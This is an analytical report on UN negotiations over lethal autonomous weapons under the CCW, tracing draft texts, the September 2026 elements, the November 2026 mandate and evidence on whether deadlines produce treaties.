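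The first part contains the definition that the principles lacked, more cautiously called a characterisation. A lethal autonomous weapon system is a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator has set its target parameters in advance or if, despite the word "lethal", it is used only to destroy equipment. A final clause allows states to exclude certain types later, which could matter to navies with automatic missile defences.

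The second part restates the general rules that the right to choose means of warfare is limited, that humanitarian law applies whatever the technology, and that its duties fall on states and individuals, not machines. It ends with a version of the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and is already in the CCW's preamble. Where no treaty applies, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

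The prohibitions come in the third part, and most of them forbid what is already unlawful. States may not use autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. Nor may they direct these weapons at civilians. A more detailed clause prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances. This is a conditional form of the ban on unpredictable weapons that the ICRC wants, because a weapon might pass the test on the open sea and fail it in a city. Under another detailed clause, which applies before any war, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, apart from a minimum quantity for training and for developing countermeasures. This clause is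 the one in the draft most like a disarmament treaty, and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions has a similar exception.

The same part deals with the human role. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed, according to the draft, to keep the use and effects of the weapons lawful, and states "should" ensure it through five measures:

- They should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
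- They should make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its own mission without a human, including through learning in the field.
- They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.
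- They should confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These measures are close to the restrictions that Guterres and Spoljaric requested in October 2023, but they wanted binding law and the draft only makes recommendations. Taken literally, the last recommendation would keep autonomous weapons from attacking people, because a person is not an object.

The fourth part covers the weapon's whole life, from legal reviews and realistic testing to training. It asks states to reduce bias in the data and automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too readily. The fifth part, on accountability, repeats the principle that no one can transfer responsibility to a machine. It adds that states "must" ensure that individuals can be held to account and have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may involve violations, and that they "should" provide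 interfaces that operators can understand.

### How one clause changed between 2019 and 2026

The clause on legal reviews appears in both texts, but bargaining changed its wording. In the 2019 principle, states "must" determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, in accordance with their existing obligations. In the draft of December 2025, they "should" conduct such reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". The new wording was weaker but broader, because a recommendation could apply equally to states that had never accepted Article 36. The draft also encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily, and it called for existing weapons to be reviewed again after any change that significantly affected how they find and attack targets.

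In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked GGE delegates to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from this wording (*Box IV*, 2026). The coalition wanted delegates to negotiate the text into a binding instrument, and the phrase placed the whole list of measures outside states' legal obligations.

By the last day of the September session, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must" again, according to a statement by Türkiye in the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Türkiye accepted the word on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews "in accordance with its own obligations". The chair had already amended the clause to allow for differences between national obligations. Ireland told the September committee that reviews after modification had been removed, and the United States listed them among the matters that needed more time. After seven years of work,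 the core of the clause was roughly back where it stood in 2019.

The clause illustrates a difficulty that affected the whole exercise. Because the mandate left the nature of the instrument open, delegations that opposed new law would accept strong verbs only for duties that already existed. New measures had to be worded with "should" or dropped. In den Bosch faced this problem with the clause on manufacturing and stockpiling. According to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates on 3 September that some of them rejected "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He removed the paragraph, noting that it might return in future negotiations.

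### The last session, September 2026

The group began the final week with a draft report that the chair had first circulated on 7 July. That Thursday he presented a revised version, which replaced the manufacturing clause with language from the CCW's preamble that every party had already agreed to.

Most delegations that spoke first were ready to accept the draft. South Korea said the group had already reached an acceptable text, and Canada and France could live with it as it stood. Portugal and France pointed out that these were not treaty negotiations. Switzerland called the draft "a possible landing zone" but also the minimum needed to move forward. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal of the manufacturing clause, and Belgium warned against further dilution, saying "the only way to build from here is up". Armenia would have liked the text to cover transfers of the weapons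 and the risk that they end up in the wrong hands.

Russia wanted more "fine-tuning". The United States was satisfied with the balance between prohibitions and regulation and with the text as a basis for further work, but it wanted every legal principle stated accurately and everything else clearly marked as not law. The US delegate called this "a technical exercise". But states that joined Additional Protocol I and states that never did have different existing legal duties, so a text that both accept as accurate tends to shrink to the duties they share.

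The chair moved the most contested paragraphs, those on prohibitions and human control, to an informal meeting that evening. The text also lost at least two paragraphs in a day, if the numbers in the machine transcripts are correct. The elements ran to at least paragraph 47 on Thursday, but on Friday the recommendations that follow them began at paragraph 46. On Friday evening the chair asked delegates to "stop the clock" and reconvene at half past seven. This explains why he dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) places the end of the session in the early hours of 5 September. No party blocked the report.

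AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was still not public when the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement, so the first accounts came from people who had been in the room. Human Rights Watch called the text "significantly watered down" and said certain states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on changing widely supported provisions. The final version omits design and development, ethical considerations, and any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, while earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. Brazil added that the prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited had been removed. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement for a human to authorise material changes to the mission and its targets.

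| Question | Principles, 2019 | Rolling text, December 2025 | Agreed elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weapons does it cover? | No definition | Working characterisation | Working characterisation, based on what a system can do |
| Which does it rule out? | None | Those that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Those that cannot comply with humanitarian law |
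| What must humans do? | "Human-machine interaction" should ensure lawful use | Exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Exercise "control and human judgment" |
| Does it limit making and transferring the weapons? | States should consider the risk of proliferation | States "shall refrain" if the weapons cannot comply with the law | No |

The agreed elements may be narrower than the principles in two places. In 2019 the parties affirmed that humanitarian law applies to the "potential development and use" of these weapons, and that ethical perspectives should guide the work. If Human Rights Watch's account is exact, the 2026 text includes neither development nor ethics. The principles remain in place, and the Indian delegate told the September committee that the elements "build upon and concretize" them. Still, a government that prefers the later text can now point out that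 the same parties left development and ethics out of it.

### Convergence or restatement

Before joining the consensus, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the elements create no legal obligations, that each "must" reflects only existing ones, and that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard. Türkiye also recalled its position that the group's work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding instrument. By contrast, In den Bosch argued that delegations had agreed on issues that had occupied the group since it began, and that the CCW could now continue from a stronger position than ever before.

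The chair's claim is best supported on the definition, because humanitarian law contains no description of an autonomous weapon that the text could have restated. According to the understanding that in den Bosch read out on 4 September, the definition covers a system based on what it "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended. The group considered proposals to base the definition on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. Under those proposals, a government could have argued that its drone fell outside the definition because it had built the drone for human operators and used the autonomous mode only occasionally.

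The chair's understanding also distinguishes between two similar uses. If soldiers identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen a "specific group of targets", and the attack apparently falls outside the characterisation. A weapon sent to find and attack whatever tanks it recognises in an area falls inside it, because the system itself decides which objects to hit. Armies could disagree about intermediate cases, such as a formation that scatters before the weapon arrives. Colombia and Ireland both regard the chair's statement as part of what they accepted, but it carries less weight than the agreed text, and states may still revise the working characterisation.

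The sceptics have a stronger case on the prohibitions. A rule against using weapons that cannot be used lawfully adds no limit to existing law. It may still be useful because it commits states to the idea that some autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves, but the GGE had already agreed on that in 2023. The clause on effects would have given armies more definite guidance, and Brazil argued that by leaving it out the group fell short even of existing law. Additional Protocol I does classify as indiscriminate any attack with means whose effects a commander cannot limit as the protocol requires, so on this point the elements do not fully restate the law that binds most of the parties.

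Progress on human control is the hardest to judge. In 2019 the parties could agree only on "interaction". In 2026 Russia and the United States accepted that control and human judgement are necessary for compliance, along with a basic list of measures to put them into practice. Treaty supporters see this as the main gain, and the ICRC's representative told the September committee that its inclusion was "significant". In the December 2025 text, "human" applied to both judgement and control, but in the version that delegates quoted in September it appears only before judgement. The drafters may have seen no difference, but Italy described the human element as something exercised "directly or indirectly", and an army could interpret indirect control to include limits that engineers programmed long before. The parties have also not agreed how much control is enough. Türkiye recorded that the words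 do not require constant direct human control in every phase of use, and Russia still says that each state should choose its own methods of control.

The ICRC sees the report's main shortcoming as recalling general rules without translating them into operational guidance for people who develop and use the weapons. The ICRC's case for a treaty rests on the claim that states can interpret these rules differently, so agreement on what they mean for a drone that picks its own targets would be useful even if it added no new duty. The GGE reached such agreement on the description of the weapon and, in part, on human control. States can still interpret the law as they please on reviews after modification and on how far a system may alter its own mission.

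The rolling text also gave governments something to support. Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 CCW parties as ready to negotiate on it. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch put the number at 70, or 76 with states outside the convention. During that session, Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African parties in favour of moving to negotiations, even though the text had been weakened. Norway listed its shortcomings to the September committee and then said, "We just needed a starting point, and now we have one". A government can welcome a starting point without being satisfied with its contents, so these numbers are better evidence of demand for a treaty than of agreement on its substance.

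They also did not change the position of the states that had to agree. The GGE's report recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, on "the possible modalities of the future work of the Group". It did not recommend negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript of the March meeting, In den Bosch had announced that he would keep arrangements for the period after September out of the discussion and leave them to the conference. This kept the dispute over a treaty from blocking the text, but the parties still had to settle the treaty question in November, after the GGE had avoided it for three years. They agreed then to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

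## The two-year mandate of November 2026

When the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the only decision the parties had to make about autonomous weapons was what the GGE should do next. The group's mandate ended with the conference, and without a new one it had no authority to keep meeting. A GGE mandate is usually little more than a paragraph that sets the group's task, the form of its result, its meeting days and a date for its report. Delegations negotiated that paragraph for weeks beforehand and for five days in Geneva, finishing at about 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

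### The opening proposals

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the first proposal in October, asking for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, Løvold reported. The GGE had needed 30 days over three years to agree on elements with no legal force, so the seven states were asking for a draft protocol in less time than the group had taken to write its outline. Their timetable matched the one-year limit that Stop Killer Robots wanted, and the ICRC also called for binding rules within a year.

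On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference committee handling the mandate, circulated his own draft. He proposed 15 negotiating days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. This gave opponents of a treaty an extra year but conceded nothing on substance, because states would still have to negotiate a protocol. Norway was already pressing for a strong mandate covering both prohibitions and regulations, and Egypt for a fixed end date. The US State Department declined to comment on the draft, and Russia's mission in Geneva did not answer Løvold's questions. Løvold noted that the CCW had not produced a new protocol since the 2003 one on explosive remnants of war.

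### Four years of votes in New York

Schialer and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who was to preside over the conference, began private consultations with missions in Geneva on 28 October. The next day the General Assembly's First Committee voted on its fourth annual resolution on autonomous weapons, which let supporters of a treaty show how many states were on their side just as the bargaining started.

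| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW finish the elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

Support was nearly complete from the beginning and has stayed about level, even though the sponsors asked for more each year. The full Assembly votes some weeks after the committee, and its totals differ a little because attendance differs. In the Assembly, 152 states voted in favour in December 2023 and 166 in December 2024. No Assembly result for the 2026 resolution is known as of early December.

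The opposition changed more than the majority did. India voted against the resolution in 2023 and has not done so since. The United States and Israel did not vote against the first two resolutions but voted against the next two, together with Russia, Belarus and North Korea. The states seeking a treaty therefore entered the review conference with the United States further from their position than when Guterres set his target.

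The 163 votes for the resolution were not necessarily votes for a treaty, because its sponsors asked for negotiations on "an instrument", a word that also covers a non-binding one. Reuters put the number of states that wanted legally binding rules at about 100, and Human Rights Watch had counted 76 that would negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Two EU diplomats later told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye had resisted binding rules in Geneva alongside the United States and Israel (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). None of the first four had voted against the resolution three weeks earlier. The diplomats spoke anonymously and had an interest in spreading the blame, but their account is consistent with the vote, since a government can favour a non-binding instrument and oppose a treaty.

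### Five days in Geneva

Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed that states spend five years discussing optional guidelines, according to APR's *Killer robots* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR. Schialer's proposal, by contrast, was for two years of negotiations on a protocol.

The CCW's parties also adopt their agenda and rules of procedure by consensus, so a government that dislikes a subject can hold up a meeting before anyone reaches it. Infocom, a Greek news site, reported that, according to diplomats, Russia's objections to the procedural rules had led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Stanciuc relays Politico's account that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates met informally instead.

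Informal meetings allowed the bargaining to continue, but they usually leave no official record, so a government can resist wording without defending its position in public. Most of what outsiders know about who refused what in November comes from unnamed diplomats. The observers whom Russia excluded also had less chance to influence the text.

The parties also did not examine how well states are carrying out the convention and its protocols, which a review conference is meant to do. Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said she was disappointed, particularly as conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing, and blamed procedural disagreements. The next review conference is not due until 2031, although the parties could take up some of this work at their yearly meetings.

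Those meetings have not been reliable either. In 2023 Russia held up the parties' meeting for more than a day. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, because its president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, which set the dates of the next GGE sessions and of the review conference. They gave up their last chance to debate the future of the talks at a formal meeting of the parties before the year they had to decide it.

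By Friday 20 November the negotiators had moved a long way from Schialer's draft. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Reuters had seen a version in which states would "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". "Progressively" implied no particular end, and "other possible measures" came from the 2023 mandate. One diplomat told Reuters that positions were converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched". Russia kept raising objections and proposing minor amendments, and Russian and American delegates gathered round Thöni as the scheduled six o'clock close approached.

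The talks then ran about ten hours over, with much of that time spent on a few words. Thöni said afterwards that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, all sponsors of the October proposal, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had told Reuters on Friday, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands".

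Supporters of a treaty were divided, even in Europe. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be a protocol. With two large European states open to less than a full protocol, the seven sponsors would have found it hard to hold out for one.

### The adopted paragraph and its predecessors

The parties agreed that the GGE would "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, recommend what its legal nature should be, and report in 2028. Set beside the mandate of 2023 and the proposals of the previous weeks, the result looks like this:

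| Text | Task | Legal form | Meeting days | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE mandate of 2023 | "Consider and formulate" elements of an instrument | Left open | 30 over three years | Report to the 2026 review conference |
| Seven countries, October 2026 | Negotiate | Protocol | 25 | 2027 |
| Schialer, 23 October | Negotiate | Protocol | 30 over two years | 2028 |
| United States, first day | Discuss guidelines | Non-binding | Not known | After five years |
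| Draft of 20 November | "Progressively develop" rules and other measures | Left open | Not known | Not known |
| Adopted, 21 November | "Elaborate" an instrument | Left open; the group is to recommend one | Not known | Report in 2028 |

The treaty camp seems to have gained little from the verb "elaborate", since the review conference of December 2021 had already told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as reproduced in United Nations (2022). But the object of the mandate has changed from measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument, which the group was to formulate, in 2023, and now to the instrument itself. The mandate has thus moved toward a complete instrument in steps roughly two or three years apart.

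"Elaborate" is not necessarily weaker than "negotiate", either. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee negotiated a full treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The GGE's mandate uses "elaborate" without specifying a convention, and this omission was the biggest gain for opponents of a treaty.

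The ambiguity has produced different accounts. *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reported that 128 countries had agreed to open "formal negotiations" without committing to a binding result. Yeni Safak, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, wrote that the parties had chosen "develop" over "negotiate". The Associated Press described an agreement to extend discussions. Governments can be expected to differ too, with Brazil calling the 2027 sessions a negotiation and Russia calling them a discussion.

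The instruction to recommend a legal form is the clearest advance on the 2023 mandate. The group avoided the question of legal form for three years, but it now has to address it and may recommend a binding protocol. Nakamitsu stressed to reporters that the path to a legally binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed".

The consensus rule, which also applied under the 2023 mandate, limits the value of that opening. Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol, and treaty supporters can block one for guidelines. If neither side gives way, the group will probably report that its members disagree, or list the options without choosing one. That would technically fulfil the mandate and return the dispute to the parties, who also decide by consensus.

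The reference to humanitarian law also settles, at least for now, the dispute over the use of autonomous weapons by police or border guards. The new mandate has the same limit as the elements agreed in September, so such use will probably stay outside the talks. Thöni said the group would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. This resembles the two-tier structure that the ICRC has long proposed, but it is the president's description, and nothing so far shows that Russia or the United States shares it.

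### How participants and campaigners judged it

Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the result a "significant achievement". Thöni said it showed that multilateral diplomacy could still produce results in a deeply divided world. Nakamitsu was more guarded, describing a "glass half full or half empty" given what Guterres had asked for. She told countries to start work as early as the following Monday on the strongest instrument they could get. Neither could easily have called the conference a failure, since Thöni had presided over it and Nakamitsu's office needs the parties to keep coming.

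Campaigners criticised the result for falling short of what they had asked for. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate for a legally binding instrument". It said that states must still act on the First Committee's call to negotiate, implying that the Geneva outcome fell short of what the committee had voted for three weeks earlier. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said, more specifically, that the agreement did not establish the steps needed to adopt new rules.

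Coyle's point is the hardest to answer. Under Schialer's draft, the negotiating days would have led to a draft protocol that the parties could adopt or reject, whereas the adopted mandate leads to a recommendation about what kind of document the group has been writing. An instrument could be nearly finished in 2028 and still have no agreed way to become law.

The strongest criticism came from people who expect autonomous weapons to spread during the two-year mandate. NPR quoted campaigners who called the deal a "nothing burger", and one who feared that people would die because of it. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, pointed out that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons. The United States set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before its delegates asked for five years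 of talks. The case for urgency rests partly on deaths from existing drones, which by the UN's count caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. NPR noted that humans still control those drones remotely. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore not have prevented most of these deaths.

Diplomats from the treaty camp sounded more resigned. Meyer said technology was moving faster than diplomacy and that "Diplomats are very slow". One diplomat whose country wants new law called the outcome "disappointing, but it could have been much worse", according to Infocom's Greek version of a wire report. That assessment is reasonable if the alternative was the American proposal or the vague draft of Friday afternoon. The final text includes a date and an instrument, both missing from the wording Reuters quoted from Friday's draft.

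Løvold, who reports on the talks and also works for Fihn's organisation, said Friday's draft looked designed "to keep talks trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process for years to come". The adopted text has the same effect for at least two years, because governments that want a treaty now have a reason to wait for the GGE's report before pursuing one elsewhere.

### What the 2026 date changed

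The 2026 deadline did not produce the treaty that Guterres and Spoljaric asked for in 2023. It is harder to tell whether it produced the two-year mandate, because the CCW was due to hold a review conference that year regardless of Guterres's appeal. The parties had also made that conference the end point of the GGE's 2023 mandate, as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records.

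The approaching end of the mandate clearly affected how delegations behaved. Reaching Critical Will reported that the group's chair, In den Bosch, reminded them before the March 2026 session that the mandate expired that year and urged them not to introduce new ideas. Support for negotiations also grew in the final year. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, recorded that the number had hardly changed when the March session began but passed 70 within a week.

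Much of that jump came from a group of African states that joined the call together, so it reflects one collective decision more than thirty separate ones. The approaching conference is still a likely reason they joined that week and not a year later. By then they also had a fuller draft to support, the chair's version of December 2025, so the date and the text probably both contributed.

The states that had to be persuaded show no similar movement. Russia's position in November was much the same as in 2023, and the American position had hardened. The deadline brought in supporters, but in a consensus body they cannot outvote the states that object.

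The review conference of December 2021, held before anyone had set a year for a treaty, gives some idea of what might have happened without a target. *Killer robots aren't science fiction* in The Seattle Times reported that, for the first time, a majority of the then 125 parties wanted curbs on the weapons, and that the United States and Russia were the most notable opponents. The conference ended with only a vague commitment to consider measures acceptable to all, and the campaigners said it fell "drastically short". Five years later a majority again wanted new rules and the same two powers again opposed them, but the parties agreed on an instrument and a two-year limit.

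The deadline can explain at most the difference between the two outcomes, and other developments also contributed to it. Between the conferences, armies used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and the GGE wrote a text that governments could cite. Without the appeals, the parties would probably still have renewed the group's mandate, as they had done before, but the mandate might have looked more like the American proposal, with a longer period and guidelines as the expected result. The adopted text sets the two-year period that Schialer proposed, so the treaty camp did best on the timetable.

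The date may also have weakened that camp on the last night. Its governments had told their publics that 2026 was decisive, and the four that softened did so to avoid going home with nothing. But a collapse would have hurt Russia and the United States too, because both want the subject to stay in the CCW, and a conference without a mandate would have strengthened the argument for taking it elsewhere. The treaty camp could have used the threat of moving the talks only if its governments had been ready to do so, and in November there was little sign that they were.

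### What would count as progress by 2028

How much the group meets will be an early sign of how serious the mandate is. Press reports of the result don't give a number of days. If the parties keep the old mandate's ten days a year, the group will have 20 by 2028, fewer than either the seven countries or Schialer thought a draft protocol needed. The mandate lets states write an instrument, but it would be hard to take as a serious attempt if it gave them less time than they had for the outline. It also matters whether the sessions are formal. If Russia can again confine the talks to closed meetings by contesting the agenda, the group will lose time and outsiders will learn little about who is blocking what.

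The group's starting point in 2027 will be more revealing. In September it agreed on a description of the weapons and on the need for human control and judgement. It would be progress if the group treated these as settled and turned to the issues it dropped or put off, such as weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate, the review of weapons after modification, and limits on how far a system may change its own mission. Reopening the description of the weapons would be a bad sign, because the group spent years without one.

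Once delegations are drafting an instrument, even a dispute over verbs would show whether Russia, the United States and others accept "shall" for any duty they do not already have. A single new binding duty, such as a requirement that armies be able to switch off an autonomous weapon in time, would be more than the group has agreed in a decade. It would also give the recommendation on legal form something to apply to.

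The recommendation is the test the parties have set themselves. A consensus for a protocol would make the November compromise look shrewd, while an agreed recommendation for voluntary guidelines would suggest that the campaigners who wanted governments to reject the compromise were right. France's hybrid idea could produce a result much harder to judge. If the binding part only repeated existing prohibitions and the non-binding part contained everything new, governments could announce a treaty that added almost nothing to the law. Anyone assessing such a document would have to check which provisions were binding.

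Further votes in New York will be less informative, because support in the First Committee has stayed between 156 and 164 since 2023 and more of it would not change a decision that needs every party's consent. A shift among the governments that prefer a non-binding result but do not lead the opposition would be more significant. If Britain, Japan or South Korea backed a protocol before 2028, the United States would have fewer of its closest allies on its side. If none of them moves, the group is likely to reach its reporting date with the parties as divided over legal form as they were in the early hours of 21 November.

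## Whether deadlines bring treaties about

The GGE's new reporting date of 2028 will pressure a government only if it loses something by letting the date pass. As a deadline approaches, a negotiator compares the best text on offer with what she will have if time runs out. A mediocre text becomes more attractive if she would otherwise have nothing, but she can wait if she prefers the existing situation. A deadline should therefore help when every party wants some agreement and is negotiating over terms, and do little when one party would prefer none.

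### Bargaining against the clock in the laboratory

In 1988 Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published four experiments in which pairs of strangers bargained by computer over how to split the chances of winning a prize. Each pair had a few minutes to agree and got nothing if they failed. A large share of the agreements came in the last seconds. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, call this bunching "far more robust" to changes in the set-up than other aspects of the bargain. They also cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day itself.

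Their own experiment tested who gains from a deadline. One player offered the other a share of 25 tokens, worth five cents each. If the second player rejected the offer, the first had to raise it or end the game, which left both with nothing. In theory, without a time limit the first player gives away almost everything, one token at a time. With a limit, she can wait until the last second, make a single low offer and keep nearly all the tokens. The 96 participants split the tokens much more evenly than that. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens without a limit, 11.5 with a three-minute limit and 10.5 with a one-minute limit. The deadline moved the split toward the player who could make the last offer. In a treaty conference, that is usually the chair.

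A deadline can concentrate agreements in the last minute, but pairs in these games agreed less often under a deadline than without one. With no deadline, they agreed in 262 of 300 games (87 per cent). The numbers of sessions and pairs that Gneezy and colleagues give imply 450 games under each time limit. Pairs agreed in 359 of these with three minutes (80 per cent) and 351 with one minute (78 per cent).

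Other studies find the opposite effect on agreement. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled the results of many experiments and found that high time pressure made negotiators concede more and made agreement more likely. But its effect on how they negotiated was weaker in complex negotiations and against inflexible opponents. Arms treaties are complex, and the states that campaigners most need to persuade are often inflexible.

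### Why states differ from bargainers in a laboratory

Both players in these experiments get nothing if time runs out. But a government that opposes a treaty gets what it wants from a missed deadline, because it keeps its weapons, its markets or its freedom of interpretation.

An experimenter also ends the game on time, whereas diplomats can stop the clock, adjourn or arrange another session, and their deadlines can slip by years. *Bargaining and Deadlines* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2025) describes an experiment on a mild form of this uncertainty, designed to compare how often a buyer and a seller fail to agree when they have exactly 90 seconds and when they may have up to 16 seconds more.

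Finally, a treaty conference has more than two players. If a majority can decide, the others may agree without a delegation that refuses to compromise, but under consensus that delegation can hold out for more until the end.

Extending a deadline can still help. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) analyses a model in which delay harms the parties but gets them to reveal more of what they know. A deadline can make them stall, refusing concessions until the end, and extending it then only prolongs the wait. An extension helps when the deadline has produced a deadlock in which concessions stop for good. A campaign may be unable to tell a stalled conference from a deadlocked one until the last night. The model also assumes that delay harms the negotiators, which is not true of a state that wants no treaty.

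### Seven negotiations with a date

The treaty record shows more directly what happens when governments face a deadline. In the table, "one state could block" refers to practice as well as written rules, because some bodies that are allowed to vote rarely do.

| Treaty | Who set the date | Could one state block? | Was the date met? | What supporters gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Canada in 1996, for December 1997 | No | Yes | The United States, Russia and China; routine inspections |
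| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Norway and 45 other states in 2007, for 2008 | No | Yes | The largest military powers; a ban on some newer types; strict limits on joint operations |
| Nuclear test ban | Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, for 1996 | Yes in Geneva, no in the General Assembly | Yes, after a change of forum | A realistic path to entry into force |
| Verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | The convention's parties, for the review conference of 2001 | Yes | No | Everything, since the talks collapsed |
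| Arms Trade Treaty | The General Assembly, for July 2012, then March 2013 | Yes at both conferences, no in the Assembly | Missed twice; adopted five days after the second date | Full coverage of ammunition; consensus |
| Plastics treaty | The UN Environment Assembly in 2022, for the end of 2024 | In practice, yes | No | Nothing final yet; limits on production are in doubt |
| Pandemic Agreement | WHO's member states, for May 2024, then May 2025 | Not formally, but they sought consensus | Missed, then met | The annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines, postponed |

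Only the treaties on mines and cluster munitions were concluded on time without a change of forum. The biological weapons protocol, which had a longer preparation than either, is the clearest failure. The mine and biological weapons talks are useful to compare because they overlapped in time and involved many of the same governments.

### The Mine Ban Treaty, from announcement to signature

In May 1996 the CCW parties, working by consensus, finished revising their protocol on landmines. The revised protocol restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. Fifty came as full participants and 24 as observers. In his closing speech the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Nobody had negotiated a text, and he had not cleared the idea with most of the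 governments there.

Supportive governments then divided up the work. Austria wrote the drafts and held a meeting of experts in Vienna in February 1997, Germany held one on compliance in April, and Belgium held a political conference in Brussels in June. There, 97 states signed a declaration that listed the main elements of the ban and confirmed the date. Only governments that supported this declaration could take part with a vote in the final negotiations in Oslo, so they had to accept the aim before they could help write the text. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide.

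The United States had wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus, but it never opened talks on mines. In August the United States decided to join the talks in Oslo instead. It asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, a delay before key obligations took effect, a narrower definition of banned mines that would exempt some of its own, and a right to withdraw during a war. The other delegations gave the Americans an extra day to find support for a compromise. On 17 September the United States withdrew its proposals, and the next day the Oslo conference adopted the treaty. In December 122 states signed it in Ottawa.

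Missing the date would have hurt mainly the organisers, who controlled every meeting before it. The United States could stay outside the treaty but could not gain leverage by delaying, because the others could proceed without it. To finish in time, the supporters still accepted a treaty that relies largely on annual reports by its members and requires the other parties' approval for a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator. A stronger inspection system would probably have taken longer to negotiate and lost some signatures.

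Norway followed the same plan ten years later. In November 2006 the CCW's review conference failed to agree on negotiations for a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. Norway announced its own process, and in February 2007, 46 of the 49 states at a meeting in Oslo committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. States prepared the text at further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and 107 states adopted it in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

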